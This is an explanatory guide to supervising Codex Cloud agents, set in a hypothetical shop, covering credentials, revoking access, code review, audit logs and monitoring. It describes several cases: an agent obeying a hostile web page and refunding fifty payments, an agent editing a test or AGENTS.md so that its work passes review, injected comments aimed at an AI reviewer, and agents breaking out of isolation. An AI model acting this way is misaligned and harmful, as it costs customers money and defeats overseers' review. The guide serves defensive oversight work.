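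Advance permission also sets limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. The proxy blocks an unlisted domain as reliably on the thousandth task as on the first, but a person who has approved many harmless requests may not look closely at the next one.

But Omar has to decide without knowing what the tasks will be. If 60 of the 1,200 involve payments, the other 1,140 still get the payment key, including one that only corrects a spelling mistake on the contact page. If Codex asked Helen to let it use the key during that task, she would suspect that something was wrong. But Codex doesn't ask her, because Omar has already given permission.

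Advance permission is also poor at separating harmless uses of a service from dangerous ones. If test payments and refunds use the same key, Omar has to allow both or neither. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's principle that everyday low-risk actions should go ahead without friction, while higher-risk ones should stop for review.

He could publish two environments, one with the payment key and one without. The 1,140 tasks that don't involve payments could then start without access to the key. He would have to maintain both environments, and developers might habitually choose the one with the key because it always works. Limiting that environment to the payments team would help prevent this.

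Access granted in advance can also outlast the need for it. The gift-card project might finish in November, but the key would stay in the environment because leaving it there doesn't break anything. An ordinary approval, by contrast, ends after one action. OpenAI sets a similar limit in ChatGPT Sites, its tool for building small websites. According to OpenAI, a visitor can let a site read data from their connected apps while they are using the site, but scheduled background tasks can't reuse that access later.

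For libraries, test databases and other things that most tasks need, advance permission seems clearly better than asking 3,600 times. The argument is much weaker for refunds, production data and anything else that few tasks need and that could do lasting harm. Omar should leave those out of the general environment, even if Helen occasionally has to do a step herself.

### How errors spread

If Helen wrongly approves a download on her laptop, the mistake initially affects one task on one computer, but if Omar does so in the shared environment, it affects every task that starts from that environment. At 60 new tasks a day, a malicious package published on Monday morning and discovered on Wednesday evening would be in 180 tasks. If nobody noticed it all month, it would be in all 1,200 of that month's tasks.

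If Omar republishes a clean version on Wednesday night, the 180 earlier tasks will still have the package. Many of them will have finished, but a developer can return to any task whose files are still saved.

A broad credential spreads in the same way but is harder to contain. Suppose Omar meant to attach a GitHub token that could read one repository, but attached one that could change every repository. A malicious package might stay on the tasks' own machines, but any task could use this token to change code that the whole company shares. Deleting the 180 tasks wouldn't undo those changes.

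Corrections spread just as easily. If Omar finds that the environment can reach an unnecessary domain, he can remove that access for all later tasks with one edit. If the 12 developers worked on separate laptops, he would have to ask each of them to change their settings, and some would forget.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the malicious package. If the team found it within an hour, only seven or eight tasks would have it, assuming people started tasks evenly over an eight-hour day. Omar could also publish changes to a test environment first and have two developers use it for a day, so that a bad version would reach about ten tasks instead of 60.

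### Taking access back from running tasks

Suppose Omar discovers that a shared payment key allows refunds, so he removes it from the environment and republishes. Neither OpenAI's help page nor CodeReport Global's guide explains whether tasks already running lose access to the key, or whether removing a domain from the allowlist affects those tasks.

The proxy handles each request as it leaves, so a new network rule or the removal of a network secret could take effect immediately, even in a task that is already running. But OpenAI could equally well fix both settings when a task starts, to keep the environment from changing during the task.

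An environment variable is harder to withdraw, because programs in the task may already have read it or written it to a file. According to Anthropic, for example, when someone edits or removes a variable in Claude Code, an existing session on Anthropic's machines keeps the values it last read until its virtual machine is restored or rebuilt. The machine pauses automatically once the session is idle, and users can't pause it themselves, so a busy overnight session could keep using an old password for hours after someone had replaced it.

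This problem was smaller in the earlier Codex Cloud, where a running agent normally had no secret left to withdraw.

| What Omar removes | Tasks that start after he republishes | Tasks already running |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious package | Start without it | Keep it until someone removes it |
| A domain on the allowlist | Can't reach it | Unclear |
| A network secret | Start without it | Unclear, but the key fails if the payment provider cancels it |
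| A password in an environment variable | Start without it | May keep it, but the password fails once someone changes it in the database |

Omar can avoid most of this uncertainty by cancelling the key with the payment provider. The provider will then refuse it wherever it comes from, including a task he doesn't know about or a copied file. It makes sense to do this before editing the environment, because otherwise old tasks might continue to make refunds while he tests the new version.

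However, cancelling a shared key interrupts everyone who uses it. Twelve developers' payment tests may fail on Wednesday afternoon, and Codex may spend part of the evening looking for a bug that doesn't exist. That disruption is acceptable if the key can refund customers. If the key only gives slightly more access than necessary, Omar could create the replacement first, give people a day to finish, and then cancel the old one.

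Temporary credentials limit the damage from a slow response, unless a running task can keep requesting new ones. To stop that, Omar would have to change the rule at the cloud provider for which tasks can get credentials. Even then, credentials already issued might work until they expire.

Similarly, OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether a task stops if Ruth turns off Helen's cloud access while one of Helen's tasks is running. It would be risky to assume that it does. When administrators turn off file sharing in ChatGPT's Library, for example, people can't share anything new, but OpenAI notes that colleagues can still open files that were already shared.

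Omar can run a harmless test to find out whether a change to the network rules affects a task that is already running. He starts a task and has Codex request a page from a permitted site once a minute. Then he removes the site from the allowlist, republishes the environment and checks whether the requests start to fail. He can repeat the test with a network secret that gives access only to test data. Both tests are worth running before an emergency and again after major updates to Codex Cloud, since OpenAI could change the behaviour.

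## Reviewing and monitoring what the agent did

Before Omar cancelled the payment key that allowed refunds, any task started from the shop's environment could have used it. Suppose that on Tuesday night, while working on Helen's gift cards, Codex followed the instructions on the hostile page and refunded fifty real payments, then finished the gift cards. On Wednesday morning Helen would review the changes properly, find nothing wrong and merge them. The refunds wouldn't show up in her review because they don't change any code.

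Ruth can still look for the refunds in the organisation's records, and a monitoring system might have caught them as they happened.

| | Code review | The organisation's records | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Helen or a colleague, sometimes with Codex's help | Ruth or a security team | Software, or Helen if she happens to be watching |
| What they can see | Changed files and test results | Prompts, Codex's responses, users and times | Codex's actions, or some of them |
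| When | After Codex finishes, before the merge | Minutes to weeks later | During the task |
| Can it stop harm? | It can keep bad code out of the main version | No, but it can help people limit further harm | Yes, if it can block an action |

Only live monitoring could have saved the shop's money here.

### What a developer can check

CodeReport Global advises developers to review the changed files and test results before committing the work or opening a pull request. The diff is the best place to find a weakened security check or an edit unrelated to gift cards. But it only compares the code at the start with the code at the end. If Codex wrote a script to send the refunds, ran it and then deleted it, the diff would not show the script.

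Helen has a better chance of finding the refunds in the task's work log, the running record of Codex's commands and their output. But the log may show all fifty refunds only as a single command, such as `python check_gift_cards.py`, followed by "done". A task that ran all night may also have thousands of lines in its log, and few people will read them all the next morning.

She can instead search the log for the payment provider's address, the name `PAYMENTS_KEY`, and words such as "refund" and "delete". A careful attacker could evade the search with a script that assembles the address from pieces, but the search takes a minute and would catch most accidents.

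Test results are useful as long as the tests haven't changed. Suppose a gift card should cost £20 and the new code charges £24. Codex could correct the code, or it could change the test to expect £24, and the test would pass either way. Helen can run the old tests from the main branch against the new code. Some may fail just because gift cards are supposed to change how the shop works, but she'll know which failures to look at.

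Cloud tasks gained a browser in December, so Helen can also review screenshots. A screenshot of the "Pay" button is more convincing than a message that the bug is fixed, but she should still try at least one page that Codex didn't open.

Opening a pull request usually adds checks on a different machine. Many teams have GitHub or a similar service run their tests on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration, or CI. These tests can reveal that the code works only because of something Codex installed during the task, like the PDF tool in task A.

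### When Codex reviews Codex's code

Codex can also review pull requests. Reviews can start automatically when someone opens a pull request, or a person can request one by mentioning Codex in a comment. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* distinguishes an ordinary Code Review from a Security Review, which people request with `@codex security review`. Teams can write their own review rules in the project's `AGENTS.md` file. The shop might add a rule to flag any change to the code that calculates tax.

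Because `AGENTS.md` is in the repository, Codex can edit it during a task. A pull request could then contain both a risky change and a weaker rule for reviewing it. The safest response is for a person to approve every change to that file.

A second review by the same model is still useful. The reviewer hasn't spent three hours trying to make the code work, so it may notice a missing check that the first agent overlooked. The review is much less useful when both agents start from the same wrong assumption. For example, Codex might assume that the shop owes tax when it sells a gift card, although the rules for this shop make tax due only when somebody spends the card. A reviewer with the same training may well make the same assumption and find the code correct.

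Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Codex makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 pull requests and that the reviewing agent normally catches 80% of serious mistakes. If the two agents' errors are independent, two mistakes get through. But if five of the ten come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the reviewer misses all five. It still catches 80% of the other five, missing one, so six get through in total.

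A model from another company would probably share fewer of Codex's misunderstandings, but still some, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Someone who knows how the shop handles tax would be a better check on this change. Hostile text can also reach an automatic reviewer, for instance through a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the code.

People can also hand the whole process to Codex without quite meaning to. OpenAI's examples of what to ask on a pull request include "@Codex fix this CI error" and a request to address feedback. If the feedback came from a Codex review, Codex has written the code, reviewed it and responded to the review, and Helen may have read only the final summary. For gift cards, she should at least read the code that charges customers.

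Teams can get some idea of whether people take Codex's reviews seriously. OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies, describes an analytics dashboard that counts Codex's review comments at three priority levels, along with people's replies and reactions. If developers rarely respond, either the comments are poor or nobody is reading them, and the dashboard doesn't show which.

OpenAI omits the acceptance rate for Codex's suggestions because it is almost 100%. Users usually accept a change first, presumably intending to review it later, so acceptance is poor evidence that anyone has read the change.

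### How often agents finish the job

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and grew even faster for the longer ones. It also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models for users.

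These figures come from internal research at OpenAI that didn't test Codex Cloud. A missing "Pay" button is probably much easier to fix than a system that serves a large language model. But the spread from 25% to 79% suggests that the shop couldn't learn much about its own tasks from an overall success rate. Helen and her colleagues could record for a month which tasks they merged unchanged, which they had to correct and which they abandoned.

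The most important failures for reviewers to catch are those that look like successes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that assignments can appear complete but still contain mistakes that people need to correct substantially. Helen loses little time if Codex stops and reports that it couldn't start the database, but if it produces convincing code with the wrong tax rule, she may only find out from a customer or the tax office.

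Reviewing also takes longer as people start more tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. An agent-workday may produce less code than a person's day, but someone still has to judge whether the result is good.

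The shop's 12 developers each start five tasks a day. At 20 minutes per task, reviewing them takes 400 hours over 20 working days. Answering routine approval prompts would have taken 20 hours in the same period. Advance permissions therefore remove a fairly small part of the work of supervising Codex, although they do prevent long waits. Most of the work is review, and the developers will be tempted to skimp on it. They'd do better to spend two minutes on a spelling correction and an hour on the gift cards than 20 minutes on each.

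### What an organisation's records contain

On Thursday the shop's accountant notices the refunds, and Ruth has to find out which task made them. She can start with the Compliance API, which lets a company's software download records of how its members use ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI provides it only to Enterprise and Edu customers, so teams on a Business plan can use Codex Cloud but don't get these records.

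For Codex, the exports include:

- the text of prompts sent to Codex
- the responses Codex generated
- the user, the organisation account, the time and the model
- token usage and related details of the request.

According to OpenAI, the records cover both local and cloud use. They leave out people who sign in to Codex with an API key, a credential for OpenAI's developer services, instead of a ChatGPT account. A developer using such a key in the terminal could therefore do a lot of work that doesn't appear in Ruth's exports. OpenAI avoids this problem by requiring its own staff to sign in through ChatGPT and tying their access to the company's Enterprise account.

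OpenAI's list doesn't mention the commands Codex ran, its network requests or the files it changed. If Codex's last message on Tuesday night was only that the gift cards were ready, Ruth might search the exported text for "refund" and find nothing. OpenAI also refers to separate endpoints (addresses from which software can request data) for cloud tasks. These may return more, and Ruth should find out what data they return before she needs it.

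The payment provider's records are a better place to start. They should show fifty refunds at, say, 21:12, all made with the shared key. The key doesn't identify the task, because every task from the environment used it. But Ruth can use the Compliance API to find people who had Codex working at about that time. If she finds four, she can ask each to search their work logs for the payment provider's address. Helen is one of the four, and her log contains the command that made the refunds.

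This is slow, but it works as long as every record still exists. The Compliance API keeps records for only 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who want to keep them longer to download the logs continuously. Suppose Omar published a malicious package on Monday 5 October and nobody noticed until Monday 9 November. The records would go back only to about 10 October. At 60 tasks per working day, Ruth would have no compliance records for the first 300 tasks that started with the package.

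Even with complete records, she might not be able to tell which tasks used Omar's environment. The details OpenAI lists include the user and time, but not the environment. Helen may have run two tasks from her own environment that day and three from the shared one, and only those three would have had the package.

OpenAI describes the logs as append-only, which means the system adds new entries without changing old ones. This is an important strength because developers can't go back and reword a prompt they regret.

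The following table shows where people could look for different kinds of events:

| What happened | Diff | Work log | Compliance exports | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex weakened a security check | Yes | Probably | Only if a prompt or response mentions it | The repository's history, after a commit |
| Codex installed a tool on the task's machine | No | Probably | Only if a prompt or response mentions it | The machine itself |
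| Codex refunded fifty payments | No | Probably, but perhaps as a single command | Only if a prompt or response mentions it | The payment provider's records |
| Omar allowed another internet domain | No | No | Unclear | The environment's current settings |

### Are changes to environments logged?

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it logs changes to environments. In September, it added changes made through the "Codex Policies & Configurations" interface to its audit logs. Authorised administrators can read those entries on screen or download them through the Compliance API. OpenAI didn't mention environments when it announced this addition, or audit logs when it announced shared environments 18 days later.

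People create and publish environments in the Codex web and desktop apps. These seem separate from the policies interface, so there's a fair chance that the September logs don't include changes made there. OpenAI could record those changes elsewhere, such as in the general logs of administrators' actions that its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced in December 2025. But the shop would be unwise to rely on a record that nobody there has seen.

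In about 15 minutes, Ruth and Omar can test whether the audit logs for their account include environment changes. Omar adds a harmless variable called `LOG_TEST` to the environment and publishes it. Ruth notes the time, waits a while and searches the logs for the change. They should repeat the test with a new internet domain and a dummy network secret, since OpenAI might log only some kinds of change.

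If an entry appears, Ruth should check how detailed it is. "Omar updated the environment" would help her find the person to ask, but she would also want to know which domain he added and what the settings were before. If no entry appears, the maintainers can keep their own list of changes in a repository, with the date, reason and reviewer for each. People may forget to update the list, and a dishonest maintainer could leave a change out.

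Recording changes to a shared environment matters more than recording changes to most settings. Without a record, the shop might know that a package was malicious but not when Omar added it, so it wouldn't know which tasks to investigate. Even a complete log of Helen's requests to Codex wouldn't show when he added the package.

### Watching a task while it runs

Developers can follow a cloud task while Codex works, so Helen could have stopped it if she had been watching at 21:12 on Tuesday night. But much of the appeal of cloud tasks is that developers don't have to watch them. OpenAI's help page for Codex doesn't describe a monitor that checks everything in a cloud task and warns the customer about unusual behaviour.

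Auto-review and the proxy can both stop an action before it happens, but neither would have stopped the refunds, because the environment's settings permitted them.

An Enterprise customer could build a slower monitor from the compliance logs. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that new log files would be available within minutes. The shop could feed them into security software that searches for worrying words and alerts the person on duty. An alert at 21:20 would be too late to prevent the fifty refunds, but someone could still stop the task and cancel the key before Codex issued the next fifty. Like Ruth's search on Thursday, this would work only if the refunds appeared in the exported text.

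An alert from the payment provider would probably be faster and more reliable. If the provider could hold large batches of refunds until a person approved them, the shop wouldn't need to notice the attack in time. The analytics dashboard can show that Codex has used far more tokens than usual, but its usage data can be up to 12 hours old, so it is no use for catching the attack in time.

Monitoring also gives a company a second chance to catch problems when isolation fails. Isolation failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training and strengthened its security, testing and monitoring. A company has reason not to rely on a single barrier, even if it doesn't expect a similar incident from a gift-card task.

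### How OpenAI secures its own persistent agents

OpenAI also runs agents that stay active for long periods. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* (OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent) lists the measures OpenAI combines to run them: trusted control services, Codex's sandboxing, auto-review, agent identities and observability (records detailed enough to work out what an agent did).

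In general, control services are programs that start and stop agents and manage what they can use. They need to be separate from the agent's machine, because otherwise a misled agent might be able to change its own limits. An agent identity gives the agent its own account or name, so other systems can distinguish its actions from those of the person it works for.

Codex Cloud customers get some of these measures, but not all of them in an obvious form:

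| What OpenAI uses | What Codex Cloud customers get |
|---|---|
| Trusted control services | Account and environment settings, and a proxy for network secrets, all run by OpenAI |
| Sandboxing | An isolated machine for each task |
| Auto-review | Available in the desktop app, but unclear for cloud tasks |
| Agent identities | Available to some organisations, but unclear for cloud tasks |
| Activity records | Compliance exports for Enterprise and Edu customers |

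The entry on agent identities is based only on a mention in OpenAI's governance guide that the analytics dashboard shows "agent identity usage" for organisations that have the feature. The Codex help page doesn't explain how to give a cloud task such an identity, so a customer would have to ask OpenAI.

OpenAI's staff also work under tighter settings than many customers would choose. A sample of their configuration in *Running Codex safely* blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and automatically allows only a Microsoft login page and OpenAI's own domains. Codex can fetch only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. This makes it harder to leak data by putting it in a web address, because the request never reaches the attacker's server. These settings apply to Codex on employees' computers, but the shop could use similarly short lists in its cloud environments.

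*Bounded Execution Enables Frictionless Low-Risk Actions*, a summary of the same OpenAI article, describes how OpenAI uses an AI agent to examine alerts from employees' computers together with Codex's logs. The agent looks at what the user asked for, which actions were approved and what happened, then tries to explain whether Codex behaved as expected, and the security team reviews the results. Customers can get many of the same logs, but unless they already have a security team with suitable tools, they will have to build the rest themselves.

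Here too, one AI system checks another, and it could share some of Codex's blind spots. But the job is narrower than reviewing code. An agent can flag the mismatch between a request for gift cards and a batch of refunds without understanding the shop's tax rules, as long as the refunds are in the logs.

A separate identity for Codex would have made Ruth's search much easier, because the payment provider's records could have immediately identified the agent. The shop can get part of this benefit by creating a key that only the gift-card environment uses and naming it `codex-gift-cards` at the provider. If someone finds fifty refunds under that name, Ruth can start with the few people who use that environment instead of asking the whole company. She would still have to work out which of their tasks issued the refunds.
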